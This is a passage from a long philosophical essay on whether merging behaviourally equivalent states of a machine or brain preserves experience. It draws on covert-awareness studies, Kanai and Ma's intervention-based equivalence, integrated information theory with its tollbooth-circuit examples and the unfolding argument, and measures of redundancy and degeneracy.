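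The recordings also missed most of the patients who responded at the bedside. Of 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly there, only 43 (38%) responded in the recordings, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Among the patients who followed no commands at the bedside, the share with positive results ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which differed in their methods and in how they recruited patients.

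Positive results can be wrong too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran their own versions of ten published EEG analyses on recordings of patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Three of the analyses gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients, and the other seven for at most 7%. One of the three, a 2011 method that compares EEG frequencies, is among those that Bodien and colleagues cite for their centres. Among Bodien and colleagues' 241 patients, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 12 false positives, far fewer than the 60 positive results, but a rate of 23% would produce about 55.

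Neither figure applies directly to Bodien and colleagues' patients, because the centres used several methods, including MRI. Gorenshtein and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that earlier patients were false positives. Their corrected version of the 2011 method gave false positives for under 1% of new patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting.

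Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, in *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, pooled the results of 94 studies with 2,652 patients. In the studies that used active tasks, 31.5% of patients responded. Fewer patients counted as responders under stricter criteria, and more did when each patient had more EEG sessions. Chance would produce this pattern, but so would awareness that comes and goes. It is much harder to attribute the answers of the patient who responded to questions to chance.

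Anaesthetists often give surgical patients a drug that paralyses the muscles, which would also stop an aware patient from signalling. Pandit's *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) describes the isolated forearm technique, in which an inflated cuff keeps this drug out of one forearm and someone asks the patient to move that hand. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports a study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. After doctors had inserted a breathing tube, but before surgery began, 11% responded to commands, and about half of these also signalled that they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands afterwards.

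The rates vary widely between studies. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* gives 4.6% for an earlier study, but only one or two patients in 1,000 later remember being aware.

Pandit leaves open whether these patients are conscious. He points out that they answer commands but rarely move of their own accord, though one might expect someone awake and in pain to do so. Their lack of memory doesn't show that they felt nothing. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments in which, in mice lacking one type of receptor, the anaesthetic etomidate caused as much sedation as in ordinary mice but didn't impair memory. So the drug blocks memory largely through a different mechanism from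 the one that causes sedation, and a patient could feel something without remembering it.

If some of these patients are conscious, someone who holds that minimization preserves consciousness can't count muscle movements as the only outputs. If they were the only outputs, all the states of a permanently paralysed woman would be equivalent, and minimization would merge them into one, even while she was imagining a game of tennis.

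But her case does not show that experience can differ between states that no possible output could distinguish. Two states are equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, and a scanner, or a recovery that let her describe what she had heard, would distinguish hers. Researchers know about the experiences in the other cases only because people could produce some output, either at the time or later. The surgical patients could move a hand. The volunteers in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* did not respond under sedation but reported dream-like experiences afterwards.

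No clinical study could detect an experience that is hidden from every output, because any evidence of it would itself be an output that distinguished the person's state from others. *From detection to decision* argues that brain recordings can't establish awareness by themselves, because theories of consciousness disagree about which brain processes indicate it.

The closest case to an experience in a redundant state is a surgical patient who is fully paralysed, with no cuff, and whose anaesthetic prevents her from forming memories. If she is in pain, and the paralysis outlasts every trace of that pain, no movement she makes will ever distinguish her state from an otherwise identical one without the pain. The forearm studies make it plausible that some patients are in this position, since a cuff on one arm seems a minor difference. Pandit thinks the difference matters more, arguing that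 paralysis itself arouses the brain. But on his account, full paralysis is more arousing than partial paralysis, which makes awareness more likely in the fully paralysed patient.

Her two states are redundant if the only outputs counted are her muscle movements and her later testimony, unless the possible inputs include a drug that reverses the paralysis. They are also not redundant if the outputs include a brain recording that responds to pain. Someone who wants minimization to preserve her pain has to count the drug, the recording, or both.

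### Three copies of a bit

The choice of inputs and outputs also determines whether the minimal machine reflects how well a system withstands faults. Suppose a device protects one bit by storing it in three copies, and outputs the majority value, m. The input "keep" resets all three copies to m, and the input "switch" resets them all to 1 − m.

The three copies together have eight states. The device's next step depends only on the majority value m, so minimization merges the eight states into two, {000, 001, 010, 100} and {111, 110, 101, 011}. If the device starts in 000 and no errors occur, it never reaches a mixed state such as 001, so minimization deletes the six mixed states as unreachable instead of merging them. Either way, the minimal machine has two states and is the same as the minimal machine for a device with a single unprotected bit.

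Now suppose that flipping one copy also counts as an input, and that the copies don't vote until the next "keep" or "switch". All eight states are then reachable, and no two are equivalent, because a single flip is enough to distinguish any two states with the same majority. For example, 000 and 001 both have the majority value 0. Flipping the first copy turns them into 100, where the majority is still 0, and 101, where it is 1. Flipping the third copy distinguishes 001 from 010, because it gives 000 and 011.

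The timing of the vote also matters. If the device voted in the same step as the flip, it would correct any single flip immediately. Starting from 000, it would never reach a mixed state, and its minimal machine would again have only two states.

Storing three copies makes the bit much more reliable. If each copy flips between votes with probability p, independently of the others, the majority value is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single bit. An engineer could include these random faults in the transitions instead of treating them as inputs. The minimal machine would then have two states and an error rate of 0.03%. A single bit with that error rate would have the same minimal machine, so minimization would preserve the device's reliability but not the copies that produce it.

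If a surgeon replaced a triplicated circuit in a patient's brain with a single one, ordinary minimization would treat the brain before and after as the same. If experience depends on how the brain would respond to damage, the inputs used in minimization have to include damage.

### Adding internal interventions and readouts

In their June 2026 revision, Kanai and Ma allow such disturbances to count. They now call the input-output version of their view incomplete because it treats a lookup table, a circuit with feedback and a circuit without feedback as equivalent whenever their complete outputs match. Several theories hold that consciousness depends on internal features, such as feedback or the broadcasting of information across the brain, and the input-output version rules these theories out.

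The new definition has three ingredients besides the state x:

- an intervention a, such as stimulating or damaging a component, or clamping it (holding it at a fixed value);
- a continuation ω, which is the series of inputs that the system goes on to receive;
- a readout J, which is a set of variables that someone records together. It can include internal variables as well as the external output.

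Start the system in state x, apply a, run the system through ω, and record the variables in J at every moment. Call this record Tr(x, a, ω, J). Two states x and x′ are equivalent in the new sense if

Tr(x, a, ω, J) = Tr(x′, a, ω, J) for every admissible a, ω and J.

Merging the reachable states that are equivalent in this sense gives the mechanism-enriched quotient. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the external output, this quotient is the minimal machine, so the earlier view is a special case.

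The enriched quotient can keep much of what ordinary minimization discards. The three-copy device keeps its eight states if flipping a copy is an admissible intervention, and the tollbooth controller's states 3 and 7 stay separate if its top memory cell is an admissible readout. The silent mind is also kept if its variables are among the readouts. Kanai and Ma also hold that two physically distinct systems with the relevant organization are two instances of the conscious process, and this would apply to the silent mind if it has that organization.

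The minimal machine is appealing partly because it is provably unique, but Kanai and Ma say that comparable results for the enriched quotient are still an open question. They also define the enriched quotient only for deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps, so the definition doesn't cover noisy, continuous systems such as brains.

### Three machines with the same outputs

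Kanai and Ma illustrate the new definition with a feedback circuit that has two bits, x and y, and an input bit u. Its output is x, and it updates its bits by the rules

next x = y,

next y = x ⊕ u.

From x = y = 0, for example, the inputs 1, 0, 0 take the pair (x, y) to (0, 1), then (1, 0), then (0, 1). None of the circuit's four states is redundant even on the ordinary definition, because the present output shows x and the next one shows y. The example therefore concerns whether differently built machines with the same outputs count as the same, rather than which states of this circuit merge.

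One of these machines is an unfolded circuit, which has a separate pair of components for each time step (x0 and y0, then x1 and y1, and so on). It computes each component once, from the previous pair and the input. Kanai and Ma treat this circuit as having the same minimal machine as the feedback circuit. Strictly, that holds only if the unfolded circuit has infinitely many steps, or if we ignore input sequences longer than the number of steps it has. The other machine is a lookup table, which stores the right output for every input history.

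Suppose a technician wants to hold y at 1. In the feedback circuit, she clamps one component, and the output is 1 from the next step onwards. In the unfolded circuit, setting y2 to 1 makes x3 equal to 1. But the circuit still computes y3 from x2 and the input, so y3, and therefore x4, may be 0. To get the same effect, she has to clamp y2 and every later y. The table has no component that corresponds to y, unless someone builds one into it.

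| | Feedback circuit | Unfolded circuit | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where y is stored | One lasting component | A new component at each step | Nowhere |
| How to hold y at 1 | One clamp | One clamp for each step | No direct counterpart |

Kanai and Ma conclude that no one-to-one matching of interventions and readouts preserves the feedback circuit's structure in either of the other circuits, so its enriched quotient differs from theirs. They do not claim that this difference matters to experience. It does matter under a theory that ties consciousness to feedback, but not under one that ties consciousness to behaviour.

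The result depends heavily on what counts as one intervention. Changing y only at step 2 corresponds exactly to setting y2 in the unfolded circuit. The clamp causes a mismatch because Kanai and Ma count holding one component over many steps as one intervention, but holding many components, each at its own step, as several. If a coordinated set of clamps counted as a single intervention, the unfolded circuit could match this one too.

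A technician could even imitate the interventions in the table. From the second input onwards, each row of the table contains histories that would have put the feedback circuit into each of its four states. To imitate setting y to 1, she could move the table's place marker to a suitable entry in the same row. Kanai and Ma would say that this imposes y on the table, since no part of the table holds y. That may be right, but they would then need a rule for separating genuine interventions from contrived ones.

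### Which interventions are admissible

Their rule is that admissible interventions and readouts must belong to the system's own physical organization. They support this with five conditions on how to sort a system's physical states into groups:

1. Physical processes within the system carry it from one group to another.
2. Interventions change the group in a lawful way.
3. Relabelling the variables makes no difference to the structure.
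4. Causal role, not meaning, defines each group.
5. The present group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group.

These conditions exclude the strange groupings that would make a rock implement a mind, but they can allow more than one description of the same machine. In the tollbooth controller, sorting the physical states into the eight groups 0 to 7 satisfies all five conditions, and so does sorting them into the four groups {0, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 6} and {3, 7}. A coin always leads from one of these four groups to the next, and flipping the top cell leaves the controller in the same group. Both the original machine and the minimal one therefore qualify, and the conditions do not determine which would matter to experience.

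Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a system can have several such groupings at different levels of detail. They call this the grain-selection problem and leave it open. They respond that their main result is conditional. If consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic organization, then two systems that share the relevant organization at a given grain do not differ in consciousness, whichever grain that is. This is a fair reply if the aim is to argue that a simulated brain could in principle be conscious, but it doesn't help the surgeon, because merging redundant states preserves the patient's organization at a coarse grain and changes it at a fine one.

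The philosopher Tim Maudlin asked why idle machinery should affect a system's present consciousness merely because it would have acted in other circumstances. Kanai and Ma answer with a further condition, that a component counts only if it is load-bearing, meaning that it helps produce the system's current state. They count a register that the machine reads and writes at every step as load-bearing, and a part whose removal would leave the present activity unchanged as idle.

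Each copy in the three-copy device resembles both examples. The device reads and writes each copy at every step, but as long as all three agree, removing one would not change the result of the vote. All three copies count if the test is whether the device reads and writes them, but none counts if the test is whether removing it changes the result, even though together they store the bit. A theory meant to cover brains with backup circuits needs a rule for which test applies.

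Ma and Kanai rely on experiments to expose bad choices of variables and interventions. Kanai and Ma add that theories of consciousness help researchers find the system's own organization but do not create it. A theory might suggest, for example, disrupting a feedback pathway and recording the effects on perception and memory.

Such experiments can establish what affects what, but they can't show whether a difference between redundant states matters to experience, because that difference never affects reports. Researchers therefore have to decide which internal differences count by using a theory of consciousness they have tested on other cases. Integrated information theory has its own rule for deciding this.

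## Integrated information theory, on which the circuit matters and not the number of states

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a set of physical units, such as neurons. This structure consists of all the causes and effects that the units have within the set, both singly and in combination. Under IIT, two machines with the same behaviour, and even the same state diagram, can differ in experience because their parts can interact differently.

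The theory starts from features that its proponents think every experience has. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) lists five: an experience exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders and has internal structure. The theory requires the physical units behind an experience to have corresponding features. For example, because an experience is a single whole, those units must not divide into parts that work independently.

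Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe how the current version, IIT 4.0, turns these requirements into a calculation. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Put a set of units into each of its possible states and record how often each next state follows.
2. Use these records to measure how much the set's present state specifies about its previous and next states, counting all states as equally likely beforehand.
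3. Divide the set into parts and measure how much of this information the division destroys. The loss under the least damaging division is the system integrated information, φs.
4. Compare φs across all sets that overlap. The theory calls the set with the highest value a complex, and ascribes experience only to complexes.
5. Work out the causes and effects of every combination of units in the complex, and how these overlap. The result is the cause-effect structure, which determines what the experience is like. Its total integrated information is Φ, which measures the amount of experience.

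A purely feed-forward system, in which no unit affects an earlier one, fails at the third step. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, explain that the divisions used in IIT cut connections in one direction only. A feed-forward system has no connections from later units back to earlier ones, so a division that cuts only in that direction causes no loss. The system as a whole therefore has Φ = 0 and no experience.

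### When several states lead to the same one

The present state of a system specifies less about its past if several earlier states could have led to it. IIT's proponents call this degeneracy. It is largely unrelated to biological degeneracy, in which different structures can do the same job.

Hanson and Walker introduce automata with a two-digit register that is degenerate in IIT's sense, because different states can lead to the same next state. Each new digit enters on the left, the old left digit moves to the right, and the old right digit disappears. If a 0 arrives, 00 and 01 both become 00. Someone who then finds the register at 00 can tell that the left digit used to be 0, but not what the right digit was. The present state rules out fewer pasts than it would if it had only one possible predecessor, so it carries less information about its cause. *System Integrated Information* (2022)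 shows that a system's potential for integrated information depends on the degeneracy and indeterminism of its transitions, where indeterminism means that one state can lead to several.

Degeneracy in this sense differs from redundancy because it concerns a state's possible pasts rather than its possible futures. In the register, 00 and 01 have the same next state whatever digit arrives, but if the register outputs its right digit, they are not redundant because their outputs differ. In the tollbooth with the halved toll, states 3 and 7 are redundant, yet they lead to different states, and every state has exactly one predecessor. A machine can therefore have many redundant states and no degeneracy.

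### Two circuits for one tollbooth

Hanson and Walker designed their two tollbooth circuits, one with binary labels and one with random labels, to test IIT. In their version, the barrier lifts only after eight quarters. Each circuit stores its state in three JK flip-flops, memory devices that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every clock tick, a flip-flop keeps its value, sets it to 1, resets it to 0 or flips it, depending on the signals on its two input wires.

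The choice of labels fixes what each flip-flop must do in each state, and therefore how the flip-flops depend on each other:

| Quarters since the last lift | Circuit with feedback | Feed-forward circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

In the randomly labelled circuit (middle column), the first and third flip-flops affect each other. A coin takes 010 to 101 but 011 to 001, so the first flip-flop's next value depends on the third. A coin also takes 001 to 100 but 101 to 111, so the third flip-flop's next value depends on the first.

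For the last column, Hanson and Walker chose the labels by grouping states. The first digit separates even counts from odd ones, and a coin always moves the count from one group to the other. The second digit splits these groups into the pairs {0, 4}, {2, 6}, {1, 5} and {3, 7}, and a coin always moves both members of a pair to the same next pair. The third digit identifies the exact state. No flip-flop therefore depends on a later one.

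Minimization produces the same four groups when the operator halves the toll. The groups match because both procedures require states that share a group to move to the same next group on the same input.

Feedback is necessary for Φ above zero but doesn't guarantee it, so Hanson and Walker calculated Φ with the software package PyPhi. The circuit with feedback had Φ > 0 in all eight states, and the feed-forward circuit had Φ = 0 in all eight, although the two circuits have the same state diagram.

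They used an earlier version of IIT, but the current version gives the same kind of result. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small coin counters with the same input-output function and equivalent sequences of global states. The first forms a complex of three units with Φ = 21.01. The second also forms a complex of three units and has the same φs, but its Φ is only 3.64. The third has only feed-forward connections from one unit to the other two. As a whole it has φs = 0, and it splits into two smaller complexes with little Φ. So according to IIT, the feed-forward counter is not conscious as a whole, although its parts may have traces of experience.

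### What merging does to Φ

Minimization gives a list of states and transitions, but Φ depends on which physical units carry them out. Under IIT, a minimal machine therefore has no Φ until someone builds it, and whether it would feel the same as the original depends on how it is built.

Whether a two-cell version of the four-state tollbooth can have Φ as a whole depends on how the engineer labels its states. The version that goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 is feed-forward, so it has no Φ as a whole. The version that goes through 00, 01, 11 and 10 has the feedback that IIT requires. Turning the original randomly labelled controller into the feed-forward version would destroy whatever integrated experience it had, while turning the original feed-forward controller into the version with feedback might create some.

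IIT also contradicts an assumption in the proof that, given unrestricted preservation, behaviour alone determines experience. The proof assumes that isomorphic machines have the same experience, but the two eight-state circuits are isomorphic as simple automata and differ in experience according to IIT. Someone who accepts IIT can therefore reject the assumption without claiming that living tissue is special.

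Under IIT, some mergers would still leave experience unchanged. With the halved toll, minimizing the feed-forward circuit removes only its third flip-flop. This flip-flop sends no signals to the other two, so it can't belong to a complex with them, and removing it doesn't change their interactions. IIT would likewise predict no change in the patient's experience if the surgeon removed neurons that receive signals from the complex in her brain but send none back.

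But a merger can eliminate experience even if it has no outward effects. If the machine that tests primes and always outputs zero did its arithmetic in densely interconnected units, it could have a high Φ, which minimization would eliminate. The calculation of Φ doesn't include outputs to the rest of the world, so IIT would also ascribe experience to the silent mind whose output wires a technician has cut, provided that its units still form a complex.

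Even deleting unreachable states can change Φ, because the first step of the calculation puts the units into all their possible states, including states they would never enter by themselves. An engineer could therefore change Φ by making some combinations of register values physically impossible, without changing anything that ever happens in the machine. For the same reason, IIT distinguishes a neuron that happens to be silent from one that can't fire. According to Marshall and colleagues, only the first contributes to experience.

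### Which of several machines counts

IIT has an explicit rule for choosing among the many machines that a brain implements. As Barrett and colleagues explain, the result of the calculation depends on three choices of grain:

- how to divide the matter into units;
- how long a time step to use;
- what counts as a state of a unit, such as whether a neuron fires or how many times a group of neurons fires in a given interval.

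The theory uses whichever choices give the most integrated information. The resulting grain need not be the finest or the coarsest. A group of neurons can serve as a single unit if this raises φs, but Marshall and colleagues add that the group must itself have integrated causes and effects, so one can't build a conscious whole from arbitrary groupings.

The rule also rules out the idea that every machine a brain implements has its own experience. Complexes can't overlap, so if the fine-grained description of the patient's brain is the one selected, coarser descriptions of the same neurons have no experience of their own. IIT derives this from the claim that every experience has definite borders. Barrett and colleagues concede that this claim isn't obvious from introspection, but they think it is a reasonable assumption.

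On this theory, the surgery might change the patient's experience considerably even if the surgeon changed very little and her behaviour stayed the same. Suppose that a coarse grouping of her neurons has a φs just below that of the finest grouping. The coarse grouping has no experience, because only the one with the highest φs does. If merging redundant states then lowered the finest grouping's φs to slightly below the coarse one's, the coarse grouping would have the experience instead.

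Nobody can currently use the rule to advise the surgeon. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that researchers have so far measured only proxies for it. Albantakis (2025) points out in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that even for idealized networks of binary units, the number of states, subsets and divisions grows exponentially as the network grows. IIT therefore provides a criterion for which machine counts, but researchers can apply it only to very small machines.

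### A computer that simulates four units

The tollbooth circuits differ only in their wiring. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares systems that differ much more, a small network and a stored-program computer that simulates it.

The network has four binary units. The computer has 117, including registers that hold the simulated values of the four units, a program that encodes their transition rules, a clock, and a multiplexer that selects the next values. The computer needs eight updates to calculate one step of the network, and its simulated states follow the same sequence as the network's states.

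Marshall and colleagues report that the four-unit network forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has φs = 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Treating groups of the computer's components as larger units doesn't recover the network's cause-effect structure. A second network that followed different rules had a substantially different cause-effect structure, but when the researchers reprogrammed the computer to simulate it, the computer's own structure stayed simple and much the same.

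On IIT, minimizing this computer could therefore produce an experience rather than remove one. If only the four simulated values count as outputs, and eight updates count as one step, merging the computer's redundant states recovers the network states reached while the program runs. An engineer could then build this smaller machine as four interacting units. The original computer was not integrated, despite its extra states and parts.

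*Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes further, concluding from the same pair of systems that the computer as a whole does not exist for itself and so can't be a cause. That conclusion depends on IIT's view of existence as well as its calculations. The calculations concern one kind of architecture, in which signals pass through central bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are more like those of brains, could form large complexes.

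Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must name an internal structure the simulation lacks. IIT specifies one, so the remaining dispute is whether experience depends on that structure.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog argued that no experiment could establish that experience depends on the circuit. Their unfolding argument, which Hanson and Walker summarize, starts from the fact that researchers infer what people experience from what they say and do. For any system with feedback, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output behaviour. IIT may ascribe experience to the system with feedback but denies it to the feed-forward system as a whole. The two would respond identically in every experiment, so their responses could not justify ascribing experience to one and not the other.

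Doerig and colleagues appeal to results about neural networks. Hanson and Walker use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which one can build any finite automaton as a cascade of simpler ones with no feedback between them. The cascade is usually much larger than the original, so a defender of IIT could suggest that Φ reflects how efficiently a system works. In Hanson and Walker's tollbooth example, however, both circuits use three flip-flops, so they don't differ in size.

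Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is false at one level of description and impossible to test at another. They use the definition of falsification from Kleiner and Hoel's *Falsification and consciousness* (2021). Researchers use a theory to predict a system's experience from its internal workings, and separately infer that experience from the system's reports or behaviour. If the prediction and the inference don't match, the theory is falsified.

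At the level of simple automata, the two tollbooths behave identically, so researchers must infer the same experience for both. IIT predicts different experiences, so it must be wrong about at least one. At the level of combinatorial-state automata, the circuits differ only in their labels and the wiring that follows from them. Nothing in anyone's experience shows that a circuit with one set of labels is conscious and a circuit with another set isn't. A defender would have to use Φ itself to infer the difference, so the inference could never conflict with IIT's prediction.

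Hanson and Walker draw a general rule from this. If a change to a system affects nothing that researchers use to infer its experience, it must not affect what a theory predicts about that experience. Under this rule, if researchers infer experience only from input-output behaviour, every acceptable theory must predict that minimization preserves experience.

That is a strong argument for preservation, but it concerns which theories researchers can test, and experience could depend on wiring even if no experiment could show it. The argument also doesn't favour theories based on behaviour. In *Formalizing Falsification of Causal Structure Theories for Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, an earlier version of the tollbooth paper, Hanson and Walker (2020) count every behaviourist theory as unfalsifiable, because it predicts experience from the same behaviour that researchers use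 to infer it. Canonical functionalism in its original form seems to have the same problem.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines how far the equivalence of systems with and without feedback extends. It compares a network of four noisy units, each of which receives signals from the other three, with a feed-forward chain. In the chain, the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability. If a tester reads the output exactly two steps after the input, the two systems give identical probabilities from all 16 starting states, although φ is 0.28 bits for the network and 0 for the chain. But the probabilities differ by up to 0.477 after one step and up to 0.074 after three. A tester who varied the delay could therefore tell the systems apart, so this pair is not a full case of unfolding.

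Learning adds another complication. Schurger, who helped to formulate the original argument, co-wrote a 2025 paper with O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella on plasticity as a caveat to it. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) cites that paper. A feed-forward copy of a brain would have to match its behaviour after every possible course of learning, not just at one moment, so the copy would be far larger. Such a copy would still be possible for a finite automaton, because everything the brain has learned is part of its state, and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem covers all its states.

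### How defenders of IIT reply

Albantakis, who helped to develop IIT, objects that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults know first-hand that their reports usually match what they experience, which is why researchers can use such reports to test a theory. A feed-forward replacement would give its reports in the same words, but nobody has this assurance about them. Treating them as evidence of experience assumes that a feed-forward system can have experience, which IIT denies.

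This is a good answer to the claim that IIT is already false. It also explains why a defender might trust a sleeper's report on waking but not a tollbooth's behaviour, a combination Hanson and Walker consider inconsistent. But it is no evidence that the replacement lacks experience. Everyone who has checked a report against her own experience has had a brain full of feedback, so these checks can't show whether feedback matters apart from the behaviour it helps to produce.

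Defenders propose to establish IIT in humans first and then extend it to other systems. In the experiments best known as evidence for the theory, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response with EEG. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies between electrodes, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it is local and stereotyped. Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with inspiring this work, but note that the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably fit rival theories too. The results support a link between consciousness and integrated, varied activity, but don't show that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

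Albantakis also emphasizes that IIT can explain what particular experiences are like. In a grid of units connected to their neighbours, for example, connected groups of units overlap in the same pattern as regions of the visual field, which could explain why visual space feels extended. But such a grid is also useful for processing spatial information, so we can't tell from this match how much the grid's structure contributes to the feeling and how much its function does.

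IIT makes a more distinctive prediction about silent neurons. Disabling them should change a person's experience, even if the activity of all the other neurons stays the same. Albantakis says an experiment to test this is under way. But a person's report of her experience is itself a product of neural activity. If disabling the neurons never altered any other activity, even when the researchers asked her what she saw, she would give the same answer as before. The experiment can therefore detect an effect only if the effect eventually changes her behavior, and in that case the states being compared are not redundant.

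## Redundancy and degeneracy in brains

How many states the surgeon could merge depends on the kinds of redundancy in a brain. Brains contain many spare and alternative pathways, but these don't necessarily produce redundant states.

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements do. The genetic code is degenerate because several codons, the three-letter units of DNA, can specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) describes two computer models of the neural circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in a crustacean's stomach. The models have completely different ion channel and synapse properties but fire in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm despite structural differences.

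Circuits that produce the same rhythm may still respond differently to other conditions. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, point out that degeneracy may go undetected until damage or a change in the environment reveals it. Behavioural equivalence is much stricter than success at the same task. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use the example of lifting a cup with either the left or the right hand. Either hand lifts the cup, but if the person is then asked to wave with her free hand, the hand that waves depends on which one she used for the cup. Her two brain states are therefore alternative ways of doing one task, but they are not redundant.

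### Measuring how far parts overlap

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties. An experimenter injects random noise into some of a system's units and measures how much of it shows up in the outputs. If A is the group of units that receives the noise and O is the set of outputs, the mutual information between them is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O).

Here H(A) is the entropy of A (its uncertainty in bits), H(O) is the entropy of the outputs, and H(A, O) is the entropy of the two together. The result is the number of bits of information that the outputs provide about the noise.

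Let X be the whole system, with n units, and let X_j be its j-th unit. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give the formula for redundancy as

R(X; O) = Σ MI(X_j; O) − MI(X; O),

where the sum runs over all n units. If several units affect the outputs in the same way, their separate contributions add up to more than the contribution of the whole.

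The measure of degeneracy also covers groups of intermediate size. If X_j^k is the j-th group of k units, and angle brackets mean the average over all groups of that size, then

D(X; O) = Σ [⟨MI(X_j^k; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X; O)],

where k runs from 1 to n. If every unit had its own separate effect, a third of the units would on average account for a third of the information, and every term would be zero. Degeneracy is positive when groups account for more than their share.

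Three circuits, each with three switches, serve as an example. In the first, each switch has its own lamp. In the second, all three switches control the same lamp, and flipping any of them turns it on or off, as on a staircase. The third is an overlapping circuit with two lamps, where switch 1 changes lamp 1, switch 3 changes lamp 2, and switch 2 changes both. The noise flips each switch in a group or leaves it alone, at random.

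| Circuit | Bits from one switch | Bits from two | Bits from three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the overlapping circuit, the redundancy is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1. It has the same degeneracy as the staircase circuit but half the redundancy. It is also degenerate in the ordinary biological sense, because flipping switch 2 changes both lamps, and so does flipping switches 1 and 3.

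These measures have practical problems. Albert and colleagues note that the redundancy formula gives only a number and doesn't identify which parts are redundant. A system of 100 units also has about 10^30 possible groups of units, too many to work through. Kocaoglu and Alexander simulated networks of ten units and found that cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, although losing alternative pathways should have lowered it. They suggest that the measure can't distinguish a unit whose output is robust from an isolated unit whose output never changes. When they added a small chance that any unit would flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score as expected.

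Albert and colleagues instead remove a connection from one unit to another if some other route still carries an influence of the same kind, positive or negative. Their measure is the fraction of connections they can remove this way, which is 3/11 in one small example. This resembles minimization but preserves less, since an indirect route may be slower or weaker than the direct connection. It can also lead to several different smallest networks, whereas the minimal machine is unique. *Shannon invariants* (2025) avoids the explosion of combinations in another way, by calculating the average degree of redundancy without calculating every component of the information.

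Sajid and colleagues change what the words mean. They work in active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as the updating of beliefs under an internal model of the world. These beliefs are probabilities in the model and need not be conscious. If P(s) is the probability of a cause s before the evidence and Q(s) is its probability afterwards, degeneracy is the entropy of Q, and redundancy is how far the beliefs had to move:

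redundancy = Σ Q(s) log₂[Q(s)/P(s)].

Suppose the model represents that someone lifted a cup and gives each hand a 50% probability of being the one used. Its degeneracy is 1 bit, and its redundancy is 0 if it started with the same probabilities. If the probability for the right hand then rises to 100%, degeneracy falls to 0 and redundancy rises to 1 bit. If the model had started with a 90% probability for the right hand, redundancy would rise to only about 0.15 bits.

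On this definition, redundancy depends on the situation and isn't located in a particular pathway. Sajid and colleagues add that the brain has an opportunity to reduce redundancy when no sensory data arrive, as in sleep, and they connect this to work on removing redundant model parameters during sleep. If sleep does this without apparent harm, that is still only weak support for the surgeon's operation, because such pruning changes some of the brain's future responses, while merging equivalent states does not.

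### Why strict minimization might merge very little

The overlapping lamp circuit does have redundant states. Flipping switch 2 leaves the switches in different positions from flipping switches 1 and 3, but the lamps look the same, and any later flips will change the lamps in the same way. The circuit's eight combinations of switch positions therefore merge into four.

The result changes if parts can fail. Suppose a controller receives requests for lamp patterns and uses whatever switches still work. With one switch jammed, it can still produce all four patterns, so no one can tell the damaged circuit from the intact one by making requests. But if another switch then jams in each circuit, the damaged one can produce only two patterns, while the other can still produce all four. If jams count as possible inputs, the intact and damaged states were never equivalent. The same holds for a brain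 that has lost one of two pathways for a task. It may behave normally until something that can happen to any brain, such as a stroke, destroys the other pathway.

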